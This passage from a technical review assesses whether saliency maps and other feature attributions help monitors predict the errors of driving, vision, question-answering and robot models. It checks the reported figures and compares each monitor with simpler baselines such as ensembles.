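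The larger difference is what the two studies measure. Hecker and colleagues fix the share of the time that a human drives, hand over to the human at the moments their monitor rates most dangerous, and compare the result with handing over at regular intervals. With a human driving 25% of the time, the safety gain was 19% under the strictest definition of failure and 154% under the loosest, which allows errors of up to 10° and 5 km/h. This measure penalises false alarms because they use up the human's share of the driving. A monitor that always sounds the alarm would gain nothing over regular handovers, but it would get a perfect score on the measure used by Mohseni and colleagues.

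Hecker and colleagues also addressed the shortage of errors more cleanly, by splitting their data into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part, trained the monitor on that network's errors on the second, and tested both on the third. The monitor therefore learned from the fully trained network's mistakes on roads the network had not seen. It used only video and the car's recent speed and steering, and it removed more failures than Monte Carlo dropout, a white-box score, for the same amount of human driving.

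### How ThirdEye turns a map into an alarm

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) needs no recorded errors, unlike a student network. It learns what normal driving looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual, as does SelfOracle, which Stocco also led, but it uses saliency maps instead of camera images. The steering network is DAVE-2, from the same Nvidia work as PilotNet.

ThirdEye computes its maps with SmoothGrad, using the gradient of the steering angle and 20 noisy copies of each camera image. It then reduces the map to a single number. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. With $h_t$ as the map at time $t$, and width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ colour channels as before, the first is the average brightness of the map:

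$$\mathrm{HA}_t = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c} h_{t,ijc}$$

The second is the average change since the previous map, on the theory that a confident network does not keep shifting its attention:

$$\mathrm{HD}_t = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(h_{t,ijc} - h_{t-1,ijc}\big)$$

The third is SelfOracle's reconstruction error, $d(h_t, h'_t)$, computed on the saliency map $h_t$ instead of the camera image, where $h'_t$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the map.

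The first two formulas don't quite match the reasoning behind them. Stocco and colleagues expect the map to be bright and focused on the lanes in normal driving, and dimmer and more scattered before a failure. The average should therefore fall before a failure, but ThirdEye raises its alarm when the score rises above a threshold. Rescaling may explain this. If the software scales every map so that its brightest pixel equals 1, a scattered map has a higher average than one with a few bright spots.

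As printed, the change score measures changes in the map's overall brightness rather than movement of attention, because the sum of the pixel differences equals the difference between the two sums, $\mathrm{HA}_t - \mathrm{HA}_{t-1}$. If the network's attention jumped from the lane markings to the trees and the total brightness stayed the same, the score would be zero. The score would also be negative whenever the map got dimmer, but the gamma distribution that ThirdEye, like SelfOracle, fits to its scores covers only positive numbers. The software may use absolute differences, which would solve both problems.

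The remaining steps resemble SelfOracle's. ThirdEye groups the scores into windows of about one second, takes the maximum or mean of each window, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile for normal driving, for an expected false alarm rate of 5%. With one-second windows, that is about three false alarms per minute, more than most drivers would tolerate.

The choice between maximum and mean matters more than the choice of score. A single spike raises the maximum, which helps catch failures, but spikes in normal driving also raise the threshold. Stocco and colleagues could not predict which effect would be larger. In their test, using the maximum instead of the mean raised the overall F3 from 61% to 85% for the change score and from 53% to 85% for the reconstruction score.

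### What ThirdEye caught that SelfOracle missed

The test used 349 failures from one-lap simulations in which DAVE-2 left the track. They came from three sources:

- **Extreme weather:** 21 laps in the seven altered conditions from SelfOracle's original test, most of which change the lighting drastically.
- **Moderate weather:** 30 laps with rain, snow or fog at ten intensities and no change in the lighting.
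- **Damaged networks:** 20 laps in sunny weather by versions of DAVE-2 with a deliberate fault, such as wrong labels in the training data or a badly chosen learning rate. These caused about two thirds of the failures.

The table gives precision and recall with maximum windowing, averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure:

| Failures | ThirdEye, change score | ThirdEye, reconstruction score | SelfOracle |
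|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 30% / 100% | 27% / 89% | 23% / 87% |
| Moderate weather | 34% / 96% | 34% / 98% | 23% / 98% |
| Damaged networks | 69% / 100% | 69% / 100% | 48% / 74% |

The comparison between the reconstruction score and SelfOracle is the closest to a direct test of whether saliency maps are better than camera images. Both monitors use a variational autoencoder that compresses its input to two numbers. They differ mainly in that input, which is a saliency map for the reconstruction score and a camera image for SelfOracle. In bad weather, using maps instead of images improved precision but barely changed recall (89% against 87%, and 98% against 98%). On damaged networks, it raised recall from 74% to 100%.

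This pattern is what one would expect if SelfOracle cannot detect faults in the network. SelfOracle still caught 74% of these failures, which is perhaps surprising because the weather was sunny and the track familiar. Its recall on the damaged networks' failures was 97% one second before the car left the track, 70% at two seconds and 54% at three. The timing suggests that SelfOracle reacts to the unusual view as the car drifts towards the edge, and so reacts late. Stocco and colleagues describe a damaged network that missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's score crossed its threshold only when the car was already off the road.

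ThirdEye's recall on damaged networks barely changed with time. For the change score, it was 100% at one second, 99% at two and 100% at three. The maps may give early warning, or damaged networks may produce unusual maps all the way around the track. Because ThirdEye's threshold comes from laps by the healthy DAVE-2, the alarm would then sound constantly and catch every failure without predicting any of them. Stocco and colleagues attribute the steady recall to a relatively high level of internal uncertainty that these networks always have.

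A constant alarm on a network that fails only occasionally should have low precision. However, Stocco and colleagues write in one passage that they counted false alarms in normal simulations, and in another that they measured precision in the abnormal conditions. If they counted false alarms only on the healthy network's laps, a constant alarm on the damaged networks would not lower the precision. The missed bend is evidence that the alarm is not always constant, since the score in that case rose shortly before the failure. They do not report the false alarm rate while a damaged network is driving well. Drivers need that rate to be low because they rely on the alarm to know when to take the wheel, although an engineer could use even a constant alarm to identify a faulty network before it goes on the road.

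### Checking the 49% improvement

Stocco and colleagues report that ThirdEye's F3 is 49% higher than SelfOracle's. The figure comes from averages over the three groups of failures, with equal weight for each:

| Failures | ThirdEye F3, change score | SelfOracle F3, as listed | SelfOracle F3, from average precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 80% | 33% | 68% |
| Moderate weather | 80% | 69% | 74% |
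| Damaged networks | 96% | 69% | 70% |
| Average | 85% | 57% | 71% |

The 49% is 85 divided by 57. Most of SelfOracle's deficit comes from its score in extreme weather, which is far below what its precision and recall would suggest. Putting the average precision of 23% and recall of 87% into the F3 formula gives:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times 0.23 \times 0.87}{9 \times 0.23 + 0.87} \approx 0.68$$

The listed value is 33%. For ThirdEye's change score, the same calculation agrees with the listed values to within about a point.

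Averaging over conditions can create a gap like this, because the average of several F3 scores can differ from the F3 computed from average precision and recall. Suppose a monitor catches every failure in seven kinds of weather, with a precision of 77% in two of them and 1% in the other five. Its precision averages 23%, but its F3 averages 34% (97% in the first two and 9% in the rest). So the listed 33% is possible, but it requires very uneven precision. SelfOracle's listed F3 scores in extreme weather are also the same under mean and maximum windowing (33%, 32% and 33% at one, two and three seconds), even though precision and recall differ between the two.

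ThirdEye's advantage depends heavily on this number. If it is 68% instead of 33%, SelfOracle's overall F3 is about 69%, and ThirdEye's overall advantage shrinks from 49% to 24%. In extreme weather alone, the advantage shrinks from the reported 142% to about 18%. ThirdEye is still ahead in all three groups, and the result for damaged networks doesn't change.

### The 2024 re-test

Grewal and colleagues ran SelfOracle and ThirdEye again on the same collection of simulations, and ThirdEye performed much worse than before. This was not an independent replication, because two of the three researchers, Stocco and Tonella, had worked on both tools, but that gave them little reason to be hard on either one.

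Grewal and colleagues measured time using each simulation's actual frame rate. The earlier studies had treated 15 images as one window throughout, but the simulations came from different computers that recorded at different speeds, so 15 images did not always cover the same length of driving. The revised test has 265 failures. Grewal and colleagues also used the threshold that gave each monitor its best F3, which was the 99th percentile of normal scores for SelfOracle and the 95th for ThirdEye.

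They added two monitors that measure how uncertain the steering is: Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble of separately trained networks. The score is the variance of the steering angles across the repeated runs or the separate networks:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n - \bar y)^2$$

On an ordinary stretch of road, five networks might output steering angles of −1°, 0°, 0°, 0° and 1°, which have a variance of 0.4. If they output −12°, −3°, 2°, 4° and 9° in a snowstorm, the variance is about 51. The average angle is zero in both cases, so it would not show that the networks disagree more in the snowstorm.

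Precision and recall are again averages over one, two and three seconds before the failure, with F3 after them:

| Failures | ThirdEye | SelfOracle | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 19% / 94% (F3 66%) | 72% / 95% (F3 92%) | 42% / 100% (F3 87%) |
| Moderate weather | 12% / 75% (F3 47%) | 44% / 84% (F3 76%) | 91% / 89% (F3 89%) |
| Damaged networks | 43% / 95% (F3 84%) | 65% / 57% (F3 57%) | 100% / 92% (F3 93%) |
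| Average | 24% / 88% (F3 66%) | 60% / 79% (F3 75%) | 78% / 94% (F3 90%) |

SelfOracle now outperforms ThirdEye in bad weather, reversing the earlier result. In extreme weather they caught nearly the same share of failures, but about four in five of ThirdEye's alarms were false, compared with fewer than three in ten of SelfOracle's. Part of the reversal comes from SelfOracle's stricter threshold, which should cut its false alarm rate in normal driving from 5% to 1%. ThirdEye could have used the same threshold, but its F3 score was best at the looser one. The threshold doesn't explain all of the change, because ThirdEye kept the one from its original test and still lost precision and recall in every group.

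On damaged networks, ThirdEye still caught 91% of failures three seconds ahead, compared with 41% for SelfOracle. This is the strongest result in favour of saliency maps in driving, because the advantage held under a different way of measuring time and with SelfOracle at its best threshold. However, Grewal and colleagues describe their false alarms in the same two ways as the ThirdEye study, so their results don't rule out an alarm that is always on.

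The ensemble beat both tools overall, and larger ensembles did slightly better, with an F3 of 92% for ten networks and 94% for fifty. Monte Carlo dropout scored 73% to 76%, about the same as SelfOracle. These figures are somewhat inflated because Grewal and colleagues reported the best of many configurations and thresholds, but that is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the smallest of these ensembles and SelfOracle.

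Grewal and colleagues present their results as a success for white-box monitoring. Monte Carlo dropout is white-box, but the best monitor in the comparison, a deep ensemble, did not need access to the steering network's internals by the definitions used here. It compares the outputs of several networks and uses no activations or gradients. Training the extra networks requires the training data, but SelfOracle needs that data too.

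The ensemble may not have used the failing network at all. Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for the ensembles, and they kept only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. The failures of the damaged networks came from existing recordings. The ensemble therefore seems to have scored the recorded camera images with healthy networks, and it still caught 92% of the failures. When a car is badly placed for a bend, even good networks may produce different outputs. If so, the camera images did contain signs of the coming failure, and SelfOracle did poorly on damaged networks because its autoencoder, which measures only how familiar an image looks, was a poor way to find them.

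Saliency maps are also slow to compute. On a CPU, the ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and SelfOracle took 12.8. Grewal and colleagues found ThirdEye 105 times slower than the deep ensembles. If that refers to the smallest ensemble, ThirdEye needs about a quarter of a second per image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 15 images per second. A GPU would speed it up, but ThirdEye would still have to compute gradients for 20 noisy copies of every image. Stocco and colleagues had argued in 2022 that saliency maps were the practical choice because other white-box methods required too much computation to run while driving.

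### Newer driving monitors

The 2024 study appears to be the only published re-test of ThirdEye. Papers on driving monitors from 2026 tend to use SelfOracle for comparison instead. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), for example, adapts it as a baseline for a driving model that states its reasoning in words. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested the model's internal activations, rather than saliency maps, and found no clear gain from adding them to a monitor that already had the model's outputs.

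The evidence on saliency maps is therefore narrow. Both tests of ThirdEye used one small steering network on an otherwise empty track in one simulator, where the only way to fail was to leave the road. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) gives some idea of how much could change in traffic. Its monitor was designed to predict collisions up to three seconds ahead in Baidu's Apollo, a complete driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. The monitor reads the messages that the modules send each other. The baseline, an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle, received the same messages.

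When other cars cut in on a highway, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.58, little better than guessing. At an intersection it reached 0.71, well below the 0.86 of a simple time-to-collision rule. Cheng and colleagues' own monitor reached 0.77 on the highway and 0.92 at the intersection. It used the same messages as the autoencoder but was trained on examples of collisions, while the autoencoder was trained only on normal driving. Two cars on a collision course can each be driving normally, so a monitor that looks for unusual signals has little to detect. ThirdEye's scores also measure departures from normal driving, and nobody seems to have tested whether saliency maps would warn of such a crash.

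## How else can attributions be turned into a reliability score?

ThirdEye raises an alarm when a saliency map looks unusual. Other monitors use attributions to decide which parts of an input to remove, to compare two explanations of one output, or to train a separate error predictor. Most of these monitors catch some failures, but the papers rarely compare them with the simple alternative that would show whether the attributions were responsible. In the best-controlled comparison, on question answering, attributions helped a lot when inputs were designed to trick the model and only slightly otherwise.

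### Removing the evidence for a label

Checking whether a label stays the same after mild changes to an image, as Kalita and Singh did, adds little to softmax confidence except under attack. Attribution-based confidence is a similar check, but it changes the features that matter most to the prediction. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat. When a patch is added to the photograph, the classifier labels it "banana". Blanking out the pixels with the highest attributions often restores the label "yawl", while doing the same to the original photograph leaves its label unchanged. Changing pixels at random would be far less efficient, because most pixels have almost no influence on the label.

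The method computes an attribution $A_j$ for each feature $x_j$ with Integrated Gradients or a version of SHAP. It then makes altered copies of the input, choosing which feature to reset to its baseline value (such as black) with probability

$$P(x_j) = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original label.

Suppose three features all have the value 1 and attributions of 6, 3 and 1. In a simplified version that changes one feature per copy, their probabilities of being changed are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the label flips only when the first feature changes, it stays the same in 40% of copies and the confidence is 0.4. If it flips only when the third feature changes, the confidence is 0.9.

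The score is therefore low when a prediction depends on a few heavily weighted features. Adversarial patches typically cause this, but a correct prediction can also depend on a small part of the image, such as a distant gazelle in a wide landscape. A dog that looks like a cat all over could keep its wrong label in nearly every copy and so receive a high score.

With a baseline of zero, $A_j/x_j$ is the average gradient between the baseline and the input, so dividing by $x_j$ makes the formula favour features to which the output is sensitive, even if they contribute little. In the earlier example of an investor's capital, the two investments contribute 1,050 and 500 but have gradients of 1.05 and 10. The formula would pick the second investment about 90% of the time, although removing the first would reduce the capital by about twice as much. In an image, the formula can favour dim pixels,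 even though switching them to black changes little.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the published algorithm would change about one feature per copy. Changing a single pixel would rarely change a photograph's label, so the experiments probably changed many at once. A poster on the method, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, reports that masking the top 0.4% of attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with adversarial patches.

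Jha and colleagues tested the score on a classifier of handwritten digits. The score was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 26% of images from a set of letters and 19% of pictures of clothing. A monitor with its threshold at 0.85 would catch 74% of the letters and 81% of the clothing, but it would also flag 30% of the ordinary digits. Digit classifiers are usually right about 99% of the time, so almost all of the flags on ordinary digits would be false alarms.

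In these tests, Jha and colleagues compared their score with only one outside method, a calibration model that learns to convert the classifier's raw scores into better probabilities. They did not compare it with plain softmax or an ensemble. They also left out the most informative control, changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels, which would have tested whether the attributions were necessary. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, worked slightly better than Integrated Gradients, which worked better than plain gradients. These results suggest that the choice of attribution method matters, but they don't show how much any of the methods adds. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) nevertheless include attribution-based confidence among the confidence measures in their templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

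### Comparing two heatmaps of one image

A factory inspection system is most dangerous when it passes a defective part. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of heatmap to look for these missed defects.

Grad-CAM produces a different map for each class. It takes the feature maps from one convolutional layer, usually the last, weights each by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and discards negative values. FullGrad combines gradients from every layer, and in these networks its map looks almost the same for every class. Dong and colleagues interpret this map as showing everything except the background.

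If the network has missed a real defect, FullGrad and the Grad-CAM map for "defect" should both highlight it. On a clean part there is no defect to find, so the two maps should differ. The method converts each map to black and white and measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two maps share divided by the area that either covers. With $E_n$ as the FullGrad map and $E_{\text{defect}}$ and $E_{\text{background}}$ as the Grad-CAM maps, the score is

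$$\Delta\mathrm{IoU} = \mathrm{IoU}(E_{\text{defect}}, E_n) - \mathrm{IoU}(E_{\text{background}}, E_n)$$

For example, suppose FullGrad highlights 100 pixels. The defect map highlights 80, including 60 that FullGrad also highlights, for an overlap of 60/120, or 0.5. The background map highlights 300, including 20 that FullGrad also highlights, for an overlap of 20/380, or about 0.05. The difference is about 0.45. Dong and colleagues treat any difference above 0.2 as suspicious.

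Their larger test used 1,004 images of parts, 110 of them defective. They trained a standard network and a variant with an attention module, which helps the network focus on relevant regions. They also tried moving each image two small steps in the direction that raises the defect score, to make faint defects easier to find. The table counts only parts that the network had passed as free of defects:

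| Network and monitor | Missed defects caught | Good parts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 | 13% |
| Standard, heatmap overlap | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 | 14% |
| Standard, overlap after the two steps | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 | 4% |
| With attention, heatmap overlap | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 | 8% |
| With attention, overlap after the two steps | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 | 2% |

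Dong and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that confidence cannot be used to tell whether the model has made an error. But the heatmap monitor raised five times as many alarms as the confidence threshold, with almost the same precision. A fair comparison would raise the confidence threshold until it also flagged 74 parts, but they did not report this comparison. The model's confidence was above 0.95 for most of the missed defects, and also for 874 of the 887 good parts. Even if the model is overconfident, the missed defects could still rank below most good parts in confidence, so a higher threshold might find more of them.

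To achieve the 100% recall in the last row, inspectors would have to recheck 645 of the 895 parts that the network had passed, or 72%. Rechecking the same number at random would find about 10 of the 14 missed defects. On a smaller dataset, the heatmap monitor caught the network's only missed defect and flagged 21 of 105 good parts, but one missed defect is too few to estimate recall. Neither test included Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble.

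### Training an error predictor on attributions

A monitor can also learn which attributions tend to accompany mistakes. Ye and Durrett (2021) did this in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* for a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained the model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on three other sets. In one, SQuAD-Adv, each passage ends with an added sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer.

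Ye and Durrett used LIME and SHAP, masking words to get an attribution for each one, and added up the attributions for each type of word. With $\phi_i$ as the attribution of word $i$, the total for type $v$ is

$$F_v = \sum_{i \,\in\, v} \phi_i$$

One such type is "proper nouns in the question". If a question names a person but the name has little influence on the answer, the model may have answered a different question. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns these patterns from 500 examples with known answers and predicts whether each new answer is correct. The setting is gray-box by the definitions used here, although Ye and Durrett call it black-box.

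Their strongest baseline is the same random forest with the same information about word types, answer probabilities and text lengths, but no attributions. Any improvement over it must therefore come from the attributions. The scores below average the quality of the answers as the system goes from answering only the questions it is surest about to answering all of them (higher is better, and this is not AUROC):

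| Test questions | Highest probability | Random forest without attributions | Random forest with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

Attributions helped most on SQuAD-Adv, where the questions and passages look much the same whether or not the added sentence misleads the model. When the system answered only the quarter of questions with the highest confidence scores, attributions raised its answer quality from 82.9 to 92.3 out of 100. On the two more natural datasets, the gain was between one and two points. SHAP gave slightly smaller gains on all three.

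Ye and Durrett also took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and applied it to two related tasks. Attributions raised the accuracy of the error predictor, a random forest, from 74.0% to 75.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 73.6% on the other. The original model's accuracy was close to chance on the first task, so the error predictor was mostly solving the task itself. With only two possible answers, predicting that the model is wrong is the same as choosing the other answer.

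It is less clear how well the learned patterns carry over to new kinds of questions. A random forest trained on TriviaQA still beat the highest probability on HotpotQA, by 77.0 to 75.7, and one trained on HotpotQA also beat it on TriviaQA. One trained on SQuAD-Adv did worse than the highest probability on both. Results were better when the training and test data also included ordinary SQuAD questions. A random forest trained on SQuAD and TriviaQA scored 90.9 on a mixture containing SQuAD-Adv, compared with 85.3 without attributions.

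Someone with access to the model's weights can instead use the 500 examples to train the model further. Ye and Durrett found that this gave better results on SQuAD-Adv (92.7) and HotpotQA (82.5), but slightly worse results on TriviaQA (77.6). They left out features based on dropout, which needs internal access, so their results don't show whether attributions would improve a white-box monitor. LIME and SHAP also require running the model on many masked copies of each question, which is expensive when the operator pays per query.

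### Unusual attributions as a sign of unfamiliar data

Attributions can also indicate that data is unfamiliar, either for a single image or for a whole batch. *GAIA* (2023) detects single images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, based on the observation that their heatmaps tend to be messy. The gradient of the class score is exactly zero at many points in the network's feature maps when the image is familiar, but at far fewer when it is unfamiliar, so the prediction for an unfamiliar image seems to depend a little on almost everything.

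One version of the method, GAIA-Z, measures the share $\epsilon_k$ of nonzero gradients in each feature map $k$ and combines them:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}$$

With two feature maps, shares of 10% and 20% give a score of 0.22, while shares of 60% and 80% give 1.0. A second version, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient in each feature map instead of counting zeros.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each score missed at a false alarm rate of 5%. CIFAR-100 is a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, and ASH and ReAct are white-box methods that modify the network's activations:

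| Familiar images | Softmax | Best other method | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.6% | 26.4% (ASH) | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8% | 74.5% (ReAct) | 29.1% | 69.0% |
| ImageNet | 77.0% | 32.2% (ASH) | 52.9% | 37.4% |

These are large improvements on the small photographs, and the baselines are much better than those Jha and colleagues or Dong and colleagues used. On ImageNet, though, ASH was better than both versions. *GAIA* attributes this to careful tuning of ASH and describes its own scores as having no settings to adjust. But an operator would still have to choose between the two versions, and which one is better depends on the dataset. *GAIA* also reports weaker results on vision transformers, whose design does not suit existing attribution methods.

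These experiments didn't test ordinary mistakes. Every unfamiliar image came from outside the classifier's set of classes, so any label would have been wrong. The results don't show whether the gradients would also look unusual when the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, and softmax could still predict such errors better.

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) monitor batches of tabular data, such as customer records. They compute Shapley values for a set of familiar records and a set of new ones, then train a second classifier to distinguish the two sets using only these values. An AUROC near 0.5 means the monitored model is using its features as before. A higher AUROC means its behaviour has changed, and the second classifier's weights show which features are involved.

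This method has an advantage over monitoring the data directly because features the model does not use have Shapley values of zero. If a company changes how it records one of these features, a check on the data may raise an alarm, but this method will not.

The method can also detect changes in how features relate to each other. In one test, two features had the same individual distributions in the old and new data, but their correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. The model had learned to predict their product. With 50,000 records in each set, a standard statistical test on each feature found no sign of a change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the same test on the Shapley values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. However, testing one feature at a time cannot detect a change in correlation. Tracking the model's average prediction should also have revealed the change, because the average product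 of the two features rises from 0 to 0.2.

A model's behaviour can change without a loss of accuracy. Mougan and colleagues give an example where the model predicts $x_1 + x_2$, and the two features swap ranges. The Shapley values change, but if the true answer is still the sum, the model is as accurate as before. A model's inputs and Shapley values can also stay the same while its predictions become wrong, for example if shoppers with the same records start buying different things during a pandemic. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not overcome the known limits on predicting accuracy without labels. Mougan's later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), has a separate chapter on indicators of falling performance.

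*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) tries to identify which changed features are hurting accuracy. It tests its answer by restoring some features to their earlier values and checking whether performance recovers by the predicted amount. This is closer to measuring failure, but the test needs true labels and the original values, which an operator would not normally have.

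### Explaining the alarm itself

A monitor can also compute its failure score without attributions and then use attributions to explain the score. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

Like FailSAE, their monitor rewrites the network's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature gets a name, such as "gripper closing next", if that description is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, and the researchers check the name again on new runs. For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it switches on and off. With these numbers as $z_j$, learned weights $w_j$, and $\bar z_j$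 and $\bar s$ as the averages in successful runs, the failure score $s$ splits exactly:

$$s - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar z_j)$$

Suppose "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and "gripper near the bowl" has a weight of −3. In successful runs their average values at this stage are 0.3 and 0.6, but in this run they are 0.8 and 0.1. The first adds 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the score and the second adds −3 × −0.5 = 1.5. The score is 2.5 above normal, and the operator can see that the network is about to close the gripper without representing the bowl as within reach.

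The main comparison is between a monitor that uses the named features and one that uses all the activations, without names. On simulated tasks with a network called π0.5, the named features had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations. The named features caught 99% of 77 failures and raised false alarms in 3% of 88 successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for the full activations. The differences in failures caught and in false alarms are each about three runs. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began with the named features and 25 steps after with the full activations, so both monitors mostly detected failures rather than predicting them.

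However, according to an appendix, this result came from a monitor based on decision trees, and the exact split applies only to the linear score. On OpenVLA, another robot network, the named features did about as well as the full activations in three groups of simulated tasks (1.00, 0.89 and 0.92, compared with 1.00, 0.91 and 0.92). The best results there came from taking the highest of three scores, one of them tree-based, so the formula does not fully explain those alarms either.

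On a physical robot, the main monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, and both uncertainty ranges included 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these weak results to the operator stopping failed attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

Contributions that account exactly for the score can still explain the failure poorly. In one OpenVLA run, the largest contribution to the alarm, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame. An operator can learn little about the cause from that. A language model turned these contributions and the record of active features into short diagnoses. The diagnoses had the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about the same as a fixed rule using the same record (16 of 48). Ahmed and colleagues blame the low accuracy on the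 named concepts, which do not cover every stage of a task.

Also, a feature's name does not always describe its effect on the robot. When Ahmed and colleagues forced single features to stay active in OpenVLA, the arm's movement matched the feature's name for 12 of 14 types of movement. But in π0.5, activating a feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

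The only simple baseline was a rule that raises an alarm when an attempt lasts longer than 95% of successful ones. It raised the alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the named features took 10 to 28 steps. Ahmed and colleagues did not test a monitor that uses only the robot's movements or camera images, so their results do not show whether detecting these failures required access to the network's internals.

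## Does a failure predictor need faithful attributions?

A monitor that only has to flag likely errors does not need faithful attributions. An attribution is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and predictive if it helps separate the model's errors from its correct outputs. It can have either property without the other. Faithfulness matters when someone acts on the apparent reason for an alarm, and it may matter when conditions change after deployment.

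### How an attribution can misdescribe a model

One cause is saturation, where the gradient is close to zero even though the input matters. This happens in any confident classifier if the map uses the softmax probability instead of the logit. For two classes with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the gradient of the first class's probability $p$ is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla(z_1 - z_2)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so the map for the confident prediction is about 25 times fainter, even if the logits respond to the image just as strongly. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) derives the same effect for any number of classes and uses logits to avoid it. A monitor that measured the brightness of a probability map would partly be measuring confidence again.

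Integrated Gradients deals with saturation, but its attributions depend on the baseline. For the one-feature model $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ at $x = 1$, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the whole change in output from the baseline. This is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0 with a baseline of 0.5, and −0.125 with a baseline of 0.75. Each value is correct relative to its baseline, but changing the baseline changes whether the feature appears to matter and in which direction.

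SHAP, LIME and methods that cover up parts of an image also use the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs. Replacing one feature of a loan application can produce a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. The model's output for this applicant may be arbitrary, but it still affects the attribution. SHAP can instead fill in the missing features with values that are likely given the others. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires an estimate of how the features vary together.

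Realistic replacements can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, which has an average of 0, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For the input (1, 1), knowing either feature raises the expected output from 0 to 1. SHAP then gives each feature 0.5, although the model never uses $x_2$.

Attributions also vary with the random numbers used in training. Woerl and colleagues trained one image classifier 30 times from different random starting weights, and every copy had a validation accuracy of 87% to 89%. For each image, they computed every copy's gradient map and divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it. The ratio averaged 0.59, so the variation was about 70% larger than the average map. For one photograph of a golf ball, the area that a single network highlighted barely overlapped with the area highlighted in the average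 map. Attributions from SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients varied too.

The networks may really respond to different pixels, so this variation does not prove that any of the maps is unfaithful. To learn about the data, Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of tens of networks. Averaging is less suitable for monitoring a single network because it removes whatever is peculiar to that network. Woerl and colleagues also found no correlation between the ratio and the quality of the prediction, which suggests that disagreement between maps would be a poor warning of errors. Disagreement between steering angles, however, gave the best driving monitor in the test by Grewal and colleagues.

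*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit on ranking features that nearly duplicate each other. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on the first feature and the other mostly on the second. A faithful ranking has to change between these models, so a stable ranking must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied, as averaging over many models does.

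### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the saliency map at each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared the maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

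Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at certain layers on the way back to the pixels, barely changed when the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, barely changed either. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such methods are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model, including debugging and finding outliers.

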